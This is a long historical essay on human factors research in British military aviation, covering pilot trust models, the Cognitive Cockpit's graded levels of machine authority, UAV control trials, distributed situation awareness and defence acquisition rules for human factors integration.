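Victor Riley, also of Honeywell, approached trust mathematically. His paper in the Wright Laboratory volume defines a pilot's trust as his estimate of the probability that the machine's next decision will be correct. Self-confidence is the same estimate for the pilot's own next decision. Compliance, Riley's word for reliance, is the probability that the pilot will hand the decision to the machine. In his example:

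Compliance = √((1 − self-confidence) × trust)

System accuracy = pilot's accuracy + compliance × (machine's accuracy − pilot's accuracy)

Suppose a pilot makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time and the machine 95 per cent. If his trust in the machine is 0.9 and his self-confidence is 0.6, his compliance is the square root of (1 − 0.6) × 0.9, which is 0.6. Together they are right 85 per cent of the time. If the machine's accuracy drops to 50 per cent before his trust changes, their joint accuracy falls to 58 per cent, below the 70 per cent he would achieve alone.

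In the model, the pilot's trust moves towards the machine's actual accuracy. It falls faster than it rises, and it changes more slowly the longer the pilot has worked with the machine. Riley took these assumptions from psychological research on how people estimate probabilities and trust one another. They imply that a machine that becomes less accurate late in its service life is especially dangerous, because its most experienced users will be the slowest to stop relying on it.

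Riley chose some of the constants arbitrarily and had not yet tested the model on people using machines. In the 1990 version, workload also influenced the decision to rely on the machine. At Cambridge four years later, he and a colleague reported research in which fatigue, the machine's reliability and the complexity of the task affected reliance, but workload did not. The model is more useful for identifying what an evaluator should measure separately than for predicting what a particular pilot will do.

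### No surprises, and a human in charge

Taylor and Reising report that aircrew at Cambridge were willing to have an electronic crewmember provided it did not surprise them and they were always in charge.

Interviews from the 1990 meeting show how pilots applied such conditions. Mark Hicks and Ian Ross of British Aerospace questioned eight of the company's test pilots, who had 31,400 hours in fast jets between them. They used a scale of ten relationships that ran from the pilot doing a task to the machine doing it independently. The pilots would let a reliable system combine sensor data by itself if it reported its confidence level, for example "70% sure this is a Flanker", but they would not let it release a weapon. All eight also rejected a system that would automatically put the aircraft into a sharp turn to escape a missile, although they would accept a prompt to turn.

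The pilots did not want the division of work to change during a flight either, because the changes would come at the busiest moments. They thought they would trust a machine once it had repeatedly been right more often than they were. Hicks and Ross warned that eight pilots could not represent all pilots, and that younger ones might be less cautious.

Group Captain G. A. Miller, who sponsored human factors research at the Ministry of Defence, opened the Cambridge workshop by arguing that machines should do more. He said the Ministry had begun to consider human factors at the start of procurement, but integration only ensured that the parts of a system worked with one another. Future aircraft would have to "share the intellectual workload" with their crews, with the computer flying the aircraft while the human fought the battle. Miller thought aircrew should stay in command because they could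 surprise an enemy by seizing unexpected opportunities in a way no computer could.

Miller illustrated trust with an example from his time commanding a Tornado squadron. He had let crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar because the pilot could watch the system and override it. He would not have trusted the electronics alone. But a pilot who must watch everything is spared little work, and Miller accepted that sharing the work would mean taking the pilot out of some tasks. He proposed to let the machine decide routine matters alone, to use both human and machine where lives were at stake, and to have a range of predictable levels in between. The Cognitive Cockpit project worked out such levels in detail from 1998. Bainbridge's objection applies to any level at which the pilot has stopped doing the task but must still be ready to take it back.

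He also asked how experimenters could be sure that the crews they studied were representative. Each crew member adapts his technique and his level of trust to the person he is flying with. Even a regular pair may work differently from one mission to the next because of fatigue, distraction or fear. A trial of a machine with one group of pilots may therefore be of little use in predicting how it will perform with another.

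The best evidence that an electronic crewmember would need to take the initiative came from a study of human crews. A. T. Lucas and colleagues, from the software company Logica and the Defence Research Agency, analysed what five RAF pilots and five navigators said during simulated Tornado attacks. Unprompted statements of fact outnumbered questions, confirmations, discussions and announcements of action combined. Navigators spoke about twice as often as pilots, though with only ten people this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers concluded that a machine in the navigator's place would have to volunteer information regularly, and would have to infer the pilot's intentions to do this well. They cautioned that navigators may have talked so much because the Tornado showed them information that the pilot could not see.

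A machine that infers the pilot's intentions will sometimes get them wrong and surprise him. The conflict with the aircrew's conditions is limited, however, because Lucas argues for a machine that speaks without being asked, while the test pilots objected most strongly to one that acts without being asked. An unexpected turn at low level could kill the pilot, whereas an unwanted remark would take some of his attention.

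### An experiment on failed adaptation

The demand for no surprises assumes that a pilot will notice when the machine does something it should not. Taylor, R. Shadrake and J. Haugh tested something close to this in an experiment they reported at Cambridge. Twelve staff of the Defence Research Agency, none of them aircrew, worked on three computer tasks at once. They kept a target centred with a joystick, corrected four gauges when the readings drifted, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of the tanks at a set level. The joystick task was always manual, but the computer could help with the other two tasks or take them over entirely.

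The researchers told participants that the computer's judgement was imperfect and that they might have to compensate. Each participant then completed four five-minute scenarios, in an order that varied between groups, and the work became busier during each scenario. In the two "co-operative" scenarios, the computer gave more help as the load rose. In the two "unco-operative" ones, it began the same way, but just as the work became heaviest it announced that it was about to take over a task completely, then handed that task back. The researchers recorded performance on each task and, after each scenario, collected ratings on seventeen scales related to trust and awareness and on the three SART dimensions.

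Only three of the twelve participants noticed that the computer had indicated it would take over and then failed to. The others did the extra work without realising why they had it. With one exception, neither the performance scores nor the ratings showed a clear difference between good and bad co-operation. Trust was slightly higher after the co-operative scenarios, but not significantly. The exception was that fuel levels strayed furthest in a scenario where the computer had co-operated and was running the fuel task by itself, because it was worse at the task than the people were.

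The participants could not easily tell whether the computer had stopped helping or the task had become harder, since both appeared on the same screen as more work. Taylor and colleagues thought people in this position were likely to blame their own performance for any errors. They also worried that if each member of a team silently covers for the other, a commander who sees only the results might trust the team more than it deserves.

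With twelve participants and a low-stakes game, the ratings may have shown no difference because trust had not changed or because the scales could not detect the change. That nine people missed the failure does not depend on the scales, and it matters more to anyone planning a trial. This computer would have passed a test that recorded only performance and trust. Taylor and colleagues recommended that a system should check that the operator is ready and willing before it hands over a task. They also wanted a display on which the pilot could compare what he expected with what the machine planned to do.

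### Standards for trustworthy teamwork

B. M. Sherwood-Jones, of the defence systems company BAeSEMA, argued at Cambridge that no existing standard covered a system of this kind. The standards for screens and dialogue did not specifically address intelligent support. Work on safety-critical software focused on the machine, and the operator took the blame for faults in the machine's design.

He proposed a checklist of hazards to teamwork for use in a project's safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Designers would first decide whether the checklist applied by asking questions such as whether the system represents the goals of the operation, whether it reconciles conflicting data and acts on the result, and whether experienced users do the work better than newly trained users. If the answers to such questions were yes, they would need to examine teamwork separately.

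That examination would look at how human and machine reach decisions, from four points of view that Sherwood-Jones borrowed from research on management teams:

- **Rational:** whether the goals are clear and the team can handle the volume of data in the time available.
- **Empirical:** whether the right information reaches each member and someone can trace and justify a decision afterwards.
- **Consensual:** whether human and machine both contribute, and both support the outcome.
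- **Political:** whether the team can adapt when circumstances change and still respect its rules of engagement and the interests of people outside it.

Sherwood-Jones compared the state of the field with early research on how aircraft handle. Engineers had taken about 25 years to turn pilots' opinions on handling into specifications that a designer could meet. He judged that research on human-electronic teams was still at the first stage, with few agreed variables and no programme that he knew of to develop instruments for measuring them. The standard he proposed would let developers show that they had followed the best available methods, and he reasoned that they would then have given safety appropriate attention. But a developer could meet the standard and still deliver a machine like the one in Taylor's experiment, unless someone also tested the finished team.

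### Which ideas needed readable rules

The Mission Management Aid depended entirely on rules that people could inspect. Aircrew could grant it authority task by task because its designers had written it task by task. The test pilots wanted to settle the division of work before take-off. That plan and Miller's predictable levels of automation both depended on someone being able to say beforehand what the machine would do at each level. A team could meet Sherwood-Jones's requirement to trace and justify its decisions only if there was reasoning to trace.

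Even then, the engineers could read more of the system's reasoning than the pilot could. Levi's group explained that Pilot's Associate had to leave out intermediate reasoning to run fast enough in flight. It might tell a pilot to turn to a certain heading when a missile radar was tracking him, but it no longer stored the reason, which was that flying a circle round the radar hides the aircraft from it. Levi thought pilots would need the version with the full reasoning in training. Errors in readable rules could also go unnoticed for a long time. One engineer had left out an item when writing this manoeuvre by hand, and nobody noticed until the learning program produced a complete version.

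An evaluator could apply Riley's model, the teamwork audit and Lucas's count of remarks to software trained on data, because they use only what the machine does and how people respond, and need no access to its rules. The results would hold only for the version tested. Taylor's experiment is harder to transfer. He and his colleagues knew when the computer had failed its user because they had scripted the failure. With trained software, an evaluator would first have to establish that a particular handover was a mistake, and could not rely on the operator to report it.

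## The Cognitive Cockpit and graded machine authority, 1998 to 2007

After his experiment on failed co-operation, Taylor recommended that a system check that its operator is ready before handing over a task, which requires some estimate of the operator's condition. From 1998 Taylor and his colleagues at Farnborough tried to provide this estimate in the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year project for the Ministry of Defence. They put a version of the electronic crewmember into a simulator, where software estimated how well the pilot was coping and took on more or less of the work accordingly.

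*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) traces the project to a late-1980s proposal for a "Safety Net" that would fly the aircraft if the pilot blacked out in a tight turn or became spatially disoriented, and return control once he recovered. Aircrew doubted that the monitoring would be reliable or tactically useful, and the idea of overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell". The Cognitive Cockpit team therefore looked for a way to let the machine act while leaving the pilot in charge.

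### How the cockpit worked

The Cognition Monitor, one of the software's three modules, estimated the pilot's state from physiological signals, including brain activity (EEG), heart rate and blinking; behaviour, such as where he was looking and which controls he moved; his own workload ratings; and the flight context, such as altitude and threats. It produced separate estimates for sight, hearing, speech, each hand and alertness. A control station showed these as low, medium or high.

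The Situation Assessment Support System monitored the mission's progress, the aircraft's systems and the outside world, and recommended what to do about a missile or a fuel leak. Like the Mission Management Aid, it applied knowledge that engineers had gathered from experts.

The Tasking Interface Manager compared the results from both modules with the mission plan. It tracked which tasks were pending, active or complete, determined which ones the machine should take over, and rearranged the displays accordingly. It also set how forcefully each message was presented, on a five-step scale from background information to a warning the pilot could hardly ignore.

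Taylor and colleagues use a common illusion to illustrate the value of combining evidence. An aircraft that is accelerating with its nose down can feel level to the pilot. A pilot who is studying a map will not see the horizon and correct the mistake. The aircraft's instruments show the descent, his gaze and control inputs show that he is busy with the map, the EEG may suggest a heavy visual load, and the plan contains no descent at this point. A pilot might well look at a map or lose height on purpose, but together this evidence suggests that he does not know he is descending.

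### Six levels of authority

The team graded the machine's authority on a scale called PACT, for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. Each task had its own level, so the machine could run the jammer by itself while only advising on the route. The scale has three modes (commanded, assisted and automatic), and the assisted mode has four levels. These levels are named after Army terms for kinds of support, which the designers expected users to understand immediately.

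The table applies the scale to one task, releasing chaff (reflective material that confuses radar) after a warning of a radar-guided missile.

| Level | Name | Who has authority | What happens after the missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | The pilot does the task without help | The pilot decides whether to use chaff and releases it |
| 1 | At Call | The machine advises only on request | The pilot asks what to do, the machine recommends chaff, and the pilot releases it |
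| 2 | Advisory | The machine advises without being asked | The machine recommends chaff immediately, and the pilot releases it |
| 3 | In Support | The machine advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | The machine recommends chaff, the pilot accepts, and the machine releases it |
| 4 | Direct Support | The machine acts unless the pilot revokes the action | The machine announces that it is about to release chaff, and does so unless the pilot cancels in time |
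| 5 | Automatic | The machine acts alone, though the pilot can interrupt | The machine releases chaff immediately |

The largest step is from level 3 to level 4, because the pilot's silence prevents the machine from acting at level 3 but allows it to act at level 4. At level 4 the machine will therefore release chaff even if the pilot has blacked out, which makes this level useful as a safety net. It also makes a trial harder to interpret, because the recording looks the same whether the pilot agreed with the action or never noticed the announcement.

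### Contractual autonomy

Taylor and colleagues called the arrangement "contractual autonomy", taking the word "contract" from aircrew, who used it in co-operative air defence. Before the flight, the pilot agreed a level for each task and the circumstances in which it could change, delegating the work but keeping the authority. In flight he could change a level himself, probably by voice, touch screen or the buttons on his throttle and stick. The machine could also change a level, but only under rules he had accepted.

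These rules were specific. The contract for chaff, for example, set level 5 as the default. In certain circumstances, such as when less than 30 per cent of the chaff remained, the machine could drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but never to 3 or 1. The pilot could look up the conditions for each change.

The test pilots interviewed in 1990 had objected to any change in the division of work during a flight, and the contracts partly met that objection. Under PACT the changes still came at the busiest moments, but the pilot had chosen them beforehand. However, a pilot who agrees a dozen contracts at a desk may not remember them all when a missile is in the air, and an action taken under a forgotten contract can surprise him as much as an unauthorised one.

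### The demonstration of March 2001

The team demonstrated the system to the Ministry at Farnborough on 23 March 2001. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, an RAF test pilot, flew the scenario successfully several times. The scenario began five minutes after an attack on an airfield, when a missile battery appeared. The system offered to jam the radar (level 3), advised a turn (level 2) and announced that it was about to release chaff (level 4), which was running low.

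The chaff system then failed. While the pilot looked down to restart it, the monitor detected that he was not paying attention to the approaching missile, and the machine repeated a spoken warning until he acknowledged it. The machine also began an automatic evasive manoeuvre. Five seconds before impact, the pilot interrupted it with a manoeuvre of his own. The test pilots of 1990 had rejected this kind of automatic turn. A second missile exploded nearby and caused a fuel leak, and the machine recommended a new route to a diversion airfield.

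For their 2002 paper, Taylor and colleagues added an episode of disorientation to the end of the scenario. The pilot is absorbed in the route options, has not responded to advice to drop his empty tanks, and is losing height. The machine raises its authority over flight control from level 1 to level 2 and prompts him to check his altitude. It also raises its authority over jamming and flares from 3 to 4, and lowers its authority over evasive manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because the aircraft is short of fuel. When the pilot asks why the levels have changed, the display shows reduced pilot capacity as the reason.

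The demonstration was good evidence that the parts worked together and that a pilot could fly with them, but much weaker evidence that they helped. The team designed the mission to be too hard for a pilot without such aids, but Taylor and colleagues describe no comparison flights without them. They also report no workload or awareness scores and do not say how often the monitor misjudged the pilot's state. O'Dell had advised the project, so he probably understood the machine better than a squadron pilot would.

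QinetiQ inherited most of the team and continued the work. Aviation Today (2005) describes QinetiQ's F-16-based simulator, in which software assessed workload from EEG, control inputs and other measures, and pilots could choose among the six levels of automation. The company also joined a programme on the same theme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Q&A Lt. Cmdr. Dylan Schmorrow* (2005), the programme's manager told Aviation Today that DARPA had drawn on the British experience in every phase, and that QinetiQ would deliver a full simulator to the United States that summer.

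### Can physiology show workload?

The aircrew's earlier doubt about reliability applied most strongly to the physiological signals. A pilot's heart beats faster under a heavy workload, but also when he is frightened, hot or straining against g-forces in a turn. If the monitor misidentifies the cause, the machine may take tasks from a pilot who is coping or fail to relieve one who is overloaded. Taylor and colleagues accepted in 2002 that sufficiently reliable monitoring still had to be developed.

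The monitor combined four kinds of evidence to avoid relying on any single signal. A racing pulse, for example, means something different in a violent turn than in level flight, and the aircraft's data distinguish the two. This approach is sensible, but the resulting estimate of the pilot's state can still be wrong. One of the four kinds of evidence was the pilot's own rating of workload, which has the usual weaknesses of self-rating. Combining signals also improves an estimate only if their errors are not all in the same direction.

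The team's own analysis shows that physiological measures help least when a pilot is disoriented without knowing it, which Taylor and colleagues consider the most dangerous condition. A pilot who knows he is disoriented should show raised alertness and stress, but one who does not know will have a normal heart rate and a relaxed EEG because he believes nothing is wrong. The Cognitive Cockpit would then have to rely mainly on the aircraft's movements and their mismatch with the plan.

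The contracts limit the harm from an unreliable estimate better than combining signals does, because they allow a weak response to weak evidence. If the monitor's readings only suggest that the pilot has not noticed a descent, the machine prompts him to check his altitude, and he needs only a glance to dismiss a false alarm. The machine recovers the aircraft itself only when the attitude or height is plainly unsafe and the pilot has not responded or has responded ineffectively, and he can still revoke the action. However, frequent needless warnings would soon teach pilots to ignore them.

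Researchers have not settled the matter since. In *Windows into the mind*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Hamann (2026) argues that brain measurements must be reliable and valid before an assistance system can use them. Her team's research on pilots suggests that achieving this "may not be as easy as it seems".

### Testing changes that are listed in advance

The Cognitive Cockpit was an adaptive automation system, and its contracts listed for evaluators everything it was permitted to change. To test the chaff contract, a trials team could reduce the stock to 29 per cent, confirm that the system's level of authority dropped as agreed, and see whether the pilot noticed. The team could repeat this test for every permitted level of every task.

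Testing the changes together is harder. Five defensive tasks with four permitted levels each would give 20 settings to test one at a time, but 1,024 combinations. Many combinations would never occur, and the written conditions would help the team identify the dangerous ones. One combination in the disorientation scenario is worth testing because the machine gains authority over flares just as it loses authority over manoeuvres, and a pilot under stress might confuse the two.

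Some triggers are easier to test than others. The machine can count the remaining chaff, but it can only estimate whether the pilot's capacity is reduced. A team can set that estimate by hand and confirm that the right changes follow, but this does not establish how often the monitor's own estimates will be correct. To measure that, the team would need many pilots, both fresh and tired, and an independent way to tell which of them were overloaded. Taylor and colleagues write that the countermeasures could follow "provably correct pilot agreed plans". Such a proof could show that the machine keeps to the plan, but not that it has assessed the pilot's state correctly or that the plan he agreed to was wise.

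The contracts also do not list the ways in which the pilot's behaviour might change. Cansdale, Taylor and colleagues (2004) report in *Technology- Help or Hindrance?*, a Dstl review of new equipment for helicopters, that some private pilots who acquired satellite navigation trusted it too much and flew in conditions unsuitable for them, in some cases fatally. The equipment worked, and the danger came from what the pilots did once they had it. A fighter pilot with dependable automatic defences might likewise fly closer to missile batteries than before. A single demonstration is unlikely to reveal this, because such habits take time to form.

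### The Tornado trial

QinetiQ next tested how much authority a pilot could delegate to machines outside his own aircraft. In a Ministry-funded trial in October 2006, an operator sat in the rear cabin of a BAC One-Eleven, a converted airliner, and controlled it as if it were an uncrewed aircraft attacking a moving target (FlightGlobal, *Qinetiq will demonstrate MoD-funded programme in 2007*). In late March 2007, the company moved the controls to the cockpit of a Tornado.

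*QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007), the company's own account, reports that the Tornado's pilot commanded four uncrewed aircraft, three of which were simulated. The fourth was the One-Eleven, which kept a crew aboard for take-off, landing and safety. The flights went from Boscombe Down over south-west England, after the pilot and trials team had rehearsed in a simulator with the same software and hardware. Together the five aircraft carried out a simulated attack on a moving ground target.

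The pilot gave only general orders, such as to search an area and report anything of interest. The uncrewed aircraft organised the search among themselves and sent back pictures, and the pilot chose the targets and authorised the attack. On the PACT scale, the search would be close to level 5 and the release of weapons at level 3. *Controlling Teams of Uninhabited Air Vehicles* (Baxter and Horn, 2008) describes software of this type as part of a decision-making partnership with a human. The software's possible behaviours are harder to list than those of the chaff contract, because four aircraft can divide up a search in many ways.

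David Walker, the team's technical leader, told The Engineer in *Flight plan* that the team particularly wanted to know how controlling the aircraft would affect the pilot's workload. The published result is a remark by the pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, who said in Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial of possible future force package* that the task was "no more difficult a demand" than operating a sensor such as a targeting pod. The comparison is useful because fast-jet pilots know how demanding a pod is, but it is the opinion of one test pilot who had rehearsed the sortie. None of these accounts includes a score for workload or situation awareness.

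The trial was well designed in that the pilot could not give the one real uncrewed aircraft special attention. All four looked alike on his screens, and he did not know which was real. The other three were simulated by electronics in the back of the One-Eleven. The team also kept the aircraft within a few tens of kilometres of one another, because at longer range the data link might fail and leave an uncrewed aircraft isolated. This was prudent, but it made the flights unlikely to show what the pilot would do if one of the four stopped responding in the middle of an attack.

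## Human factors research on whole teams, 2003 to 2012

By the time of QinetiQ's Tornado trial, other researchers working for the Ministry of Defence had begun to study whole command teams, including their radios, screens and sensors. They belonged to the Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre (HFI DTC).

### The Defence Technology Centre

Stewart Penney reports in Flight International that the Ministry's plan for defence technology centres followed the break-up of DERA, which had left the Ministry with a smaller laboratory of its own. Each centre would be a team from industry and universities, working in one specialist field and sharing the cost with the Ministry. Human factors integration was one of the first three fields, along with data fusion and electromagnetic remote sensing.

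Aerosystems International, of Yeovil, led the HFI centre, which had no building of its own. The other members were Lockheed Martin UK, the missile maker MBDA, the software company SEA, VP Defence, and the universities of Birmingham, Brunel and Cranfield. The contract was worth about £8 million over three years, with an option for three more, and the plan covered 92 research tasks. The centre was meant to produce processes and methods that later projects could use. Birmingham's share of the work began in April 2003, according to the university's *DTC* record, and ended in March 2012, according to a later university record. A broader body, the Defence Human Capability Science and Technology Centre, also covered HFI, along with personnel, health and other themes, according to Army Technology.

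### Why HFI often failed to influence projects

HFI had been compulsory since 1997, but *Improving HFI within systems acquisition* (Newman, Bruseberg and Lowe, 2008) describes its record in military projects as mixed. Part of the centre's job was to find out why. Newman and a colleague completed a review of the barriers to HFI in October 2004, but it remained an internal report, and the centre's solutions are better documented than its account of the causes.

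One remedy was guidance, written in 2005, on assessing the human factors of off-the-shelf equipment. Such equipment is a barrier because its design is already finished. If an air base is buying a camera system for its fence, for example, a specialist can advise against the purchase or ask for a second guard, but it is too late to redesign the alarm. Another remedy was *People in Systems*, a handbook on managing a capability throughout its service life. The Ministry's chronology of HFI, published by the systems engineering society INCOSE (2016), lists the handbook under 2009.

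Tools of this kind help project teams that already want to do HFI. They are less likely to correct the old mistake of confusing HFI with equipment design, because a manager who makes that mistake will give the handbook to the screen designers. The confusion persisted after the centre closed, which suggests that a shortage of methods was not the main barrier to HFI.

### Distributed situation awareness

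The centre's best-known idea is distributed situation awareness. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), Stanton, Stewart and colleagues define situation awareness as the knowledge active in a system for a particular task. This knowledge is divided between people and equipment. The team does well if the right part reaches the right place in time, even if no member knows all of it.

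In their example, one member of a fire crew carries a gas analyser into a building. The analyser senses the gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter reads the warning and decides to get out. The incident commander, watching from outside, sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The commander does this without needing to read the meter or hear a spoken report, although a commander new to the brigade might not have understood the pause.

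Earlier theories of team awareness focused on how much of their understanding of a situation members share. Stanton and colleagues thought this could mislead designers, because people with different jobs need different information. Requiring everyone to share everything creates extra work, delays action and draws attention to the wrong messages. They preferred compatible awareness, in which each member's view is enough for that member's job and does not conflict with the others' views. Members also need meta-awareness, the researchers' term for knowing who is likely to know what.

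The researchers tried the idea on the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, using the Royal Navy's simulators at HMS Dryad. An observer sat behind one of the two warfare officers, listened to the radio traffic through the officer's console, and recorded gestures and written notes. The researchers then interviewed an expert about the decisions and reduced the answers to "knowledge objects". For example, the expert said that the plan depended on the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and the climate, which gave the objects "threat", "intelligence" and "weather".

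Twelve of the 64 objects in the finished network had links to at least five others, and the researchers treated these as the core. Identifying targets used five of the core objects, and engaging targets used ten. Stanton and colleagues speculated that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of objects a team has to manage, but they had not tested this.

Naval experts confirmed that the networks were accurate, which is good evidence that the method can describe what an operations room crew has to know. The study did not compare good crews with poor ones, so it provides no evidence that a crew whose network looks better will fight better.

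### How EAST works

The frigate study used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, or EAST. More than 90 human factors methods already existed, so its designers combined several of them instead of inventing another. According to *Event analysis of systemic teamwork (EAST)*, the method includes a breakdown of the task into goals and sub-goals, a record of who communicates with whom and by what means, and the Critical Decision Method, a structured interview about the main decisions in an incident. The analyst uses these to draw three networks.

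In an invented team at the air base, a guard watches the fence cameras, a dispatcher talks to the patrols, and a commander decides what to do. The camera software is their decision aid. It gives each alarm a location and a probable identity, such as "deer" or "person", and shows both to the guard.

| Network | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect, identify, decide, send patrol | Detect leads to identify; identify leads to decide; decide leads to send patrol |
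| Social | Aid, guard, commander, dispatcher | Aid–guard; guard–commander; guard–dispatcher; commander–dispatcher |
| Information | Alarm, location, identity, response, patrol | Alarm has location; alarm has identity; identity determines response; response requires patrol; patrol has location |

The analyst then overlays the networks. To detect and identify, the aid and the guard need the alarm, its location and its identity. The commander needs the identity to choose a response. The dispatcher needs that response, the location of the alarm and the position of each patrol.

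One simple measure of the social network is its density, the share of possible links that exist:

Density = actual links ÷ possible links

Four members can form six pairs, and four of those pairs communicate, so the density is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

Now the intercom between the guard and the dispatcher fails. Three links remain and the density falls to 0.50. The guard can still report an intruder to the commander, who can pass the location to the dispatcher, but the commander must now relay messages while deciding what to do. The report may arrive late or garbled. If the link between the aid and the guard had failed instead, the density would also have been 0.50, but the alarm would have reached nobody.

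An analyst cannot tell from a network's density alone whether losing a link would be an inconvenience or a disaster. The analyst also has to trace which information travelled along that link and whether it has another route. This is the practical meaning of Stanton and colleagues' claim that the links in a network matter more than the nodes. They proposed changing the networks to predict the effect on errors, workload and speed, but in the frigate study they had modelled the operations room only as it stood.

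### Three measures of awareness on one task

EAST's information network depends heavily on interviews. Salmon et al., from the centre, compared that kind of interview with SAGAT, in which researchers stop a simulation to ask participants factual questions, and SART, in which people rate their own awareness afterwards.

The participants were twenty students at Brunel University, thirteen women and seven men. Each worked alone as a commander in front of a wall of screens, and reports from simulated soldiers appeared on the map at set times. The task came from the Combat Estimate, the British armed forces' planning procedure. The battlefield was the university campus, and the students marked tall buildings, routes, sensitive areas and hostile areas, as well as events such as a bomb or a sniper. The researchers scored each map against an expert's version, which had 25 markers.

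The students answered SAGAT questions during the task. Afterwards they completed SART and the NASA workload index and were interviewed using the Critical Decision Method. The analysts turned each interview into a network and compared it with an expert's, adding points for matching items and subtracting points for items not in the expert's network.

Only SAGAT was related to performance. Total SAGAT scores correlated at 0.66 with the accuracy of the map, and scores on the questions about understanding (Endsley's second level) correlated at 0.69. Neither SART nor the interviews correlated significantly with accuracy, and workload's correlation of 0.33 was not statistically significant either. The three measures of awareness also did not correlate significantly with one another.

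Salmon et al. concluded that the methods were measuring different things. SAGAT's questions cover particular buildings and platoons, SART's cover general features such as complexity, and the interview's cover goals and decisions. They recommended SAGAT for stable tasks in which the experimenter can specify beforehand what a person ought to know. For real operations, where nobody can specify this, they thought other methods might be necessary, and they suggested using several together. They said the interviews' poor result surprised them, since they had relied on the technique in earlier studies. They suggested that the students were not used to such interviews and that the questions needed improvement.

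The result for SAGAT deserves some weight, but less than the correlations suggest. The questions were about features of the battlefield, and the task was to mark such features on a map, so some relationship was likely. This overlap should have raised the correlation most for the simplest questions, about what was where, but scores on those questions did not correlate significantly with accuracy. The study also provides little evidence about prediction, because no student scored more than one point on the third-level questions.

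The lack of significant correlations is even weaker evidence. With twenty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and the largest between any SAGAT and SART score was 0.375. The study could therefore have missed a moderate relationship. Eighteen of the twenty maps were also at least 80 per cent accurate, which left little variation in performance to correlate with any measure. The study gives a trials team good reason not to substitute one measure for another, but it does not prove that SART and the interviews are worthless.

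Supporters of distributed situation awareness tested the interview used to build the theory's networks, and it did not distinguish better commanders from worse ones. This raises a difficulty for the theory, although the students in the test worked alone and the method was meant to describe how knowledge moves around a team.

### Whose awareness is it?

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley rejects the criticisms of her theory and attributes them to misreadings, such as the belief that her three levels form a fixed sequence. She also disputes that equipment can have situation awareness, arguing that it exists in people's minds.

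This is because her definition requires a person to understand what is happening, whereas a gas analyser only compares a number with a threshold. Calling the analyser aware could also distract an accident investigator from the most important question, which is whether anyone understood the reading.

Neville Stanton and his colleagues have two replies. The first is that their 2006 paper claims only that equipment is aware at least in the sense that it holds information relevant to the situation. If so, much of the disagreement is about the word "aware", and both sides can agree that the analyser has the reading and the firefighter has to interpret it.

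The second, more substantial reply is that adding up what each person knows cannot explain how the whole system behaves. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science* (2017), illustrate this with Air France flight 447, an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the three tubes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had a reliable speed. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, what to do with the controls, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling fast. An investigator who looked only at the pilots would find that their understanding was wrong, but would not ask why the aircraft never showed them the reason for the disconnection. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) takes this argument to its limit and contends that systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

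That goes too far for cockpit testing, because information can arrive at the right place and still be misunderstood, and only questioning the crew will reveal it. The 2017 review is more accommodating, accepting that Endsley's approach suits tasks with a known right answer, such as a pre-flight checklist, and recommending that the theory be chosen to fit the problem. Network analysis is better for finding where a message could fail to arrive, and SAGAT for finding out whether the recipient understood it.

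### When one node changes

Unlike the workload and awareness scales, EAST gives the machine its own node, so analysts can see some changes in a learned partner. Suppose a new release of the camera software sends its alarms to the dispatcher as well as to the guard. The social network gains a fifth link, and its density rises from 0.67 to 0.83. An analyst who observed the team before and after the release might also find that the dispatcher had begun sending patrols without waiting for the guard to check the picture. The guard's and commander's workload scores might not show that the team had dropped this safeguard.

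Other changes do not alter the drawing. If the new release labels a crawling man as windblown plastic, the aid still sends an identity to the guard, the guard still reports to the commander, and the density is still 0.67, because a link shows that information passes, whether or not it is true. To detect the error, the analyst would have to compare the label with what was at the fence, which requires the kind of known answer that SAGAT uses.

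Meta-awareness is more relevant to this problem because it includes the guard's sense of when to doubt the software. A new software release can disrupt that sense even when every team member keeps the same job and connections. Stanton and colleagues identified the right thing to examine, but the frigate study did not score it.

They also observed that one team member may make up for another's loss of awareness, which helps in operations but can hide the loss in a trial. A network drawn from Taylor's experiment on failed co-operation would have shown the work getting done, although most participants had not noticed the computer's failure.

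Salmon et al. found that analysing their interviews took a long time, even for twenty people doing one short task. If a contractor issues new software every three months, the team may be using another version before the analyst has finished the networks for the previous one. *Analysing dynamic work systems using DynEAST* presents an extension of EAST for systems that change over time, and states that the development of such methods has stagnated. Stanton (2023) now includes among the principles of distributed situation awareness that changes in how a system's parts connect may change the system's awareness. An analyst can model such a change only after learning that it has occurred, and a retrained camera may give no sign of it until the camera misses an intruder.

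## Acquisition rules and systems that change, 2015 to 2026

The rules under which the Ministry bought the camera software largely determine whether anyone tests a new release before a guard has to rely on it. JSP 912 sets out the HFI process that acquisition projects must follow. The Ministry uses JSPs (Joint Service Publications) to issue rules that bind all three services. Def Stan 00-251 supplies human factors requirements that a project can put into a contract. JSP 936, issued in 2024, covers AI.

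### The rewrite of 2015

The previous standard, Def Stan 00-250 of 2008, had grown to more than 1,000 pages. Anthony and Boardman report that the Ministry's HFI documents conflicted with one another and that none of them set out a common process. In 2015 the Ministry introduced Def Stan 00-251, revised JSP 912, and created an internal website for the supporting guides and templates.

The HFI team also listed what went wrong on projects. Users became involved too late, at trials near the end of development, when the requirements were finally clear but the design could no longer change. Contractors, who had kept their estimates low to win the work, feared that users' comments would cause delay and expense, and became less willing to consult them as a programme went on. Usability faults then became something to bargain over. What feedback there was concerned technical failures, not equipment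 that was hard to use.

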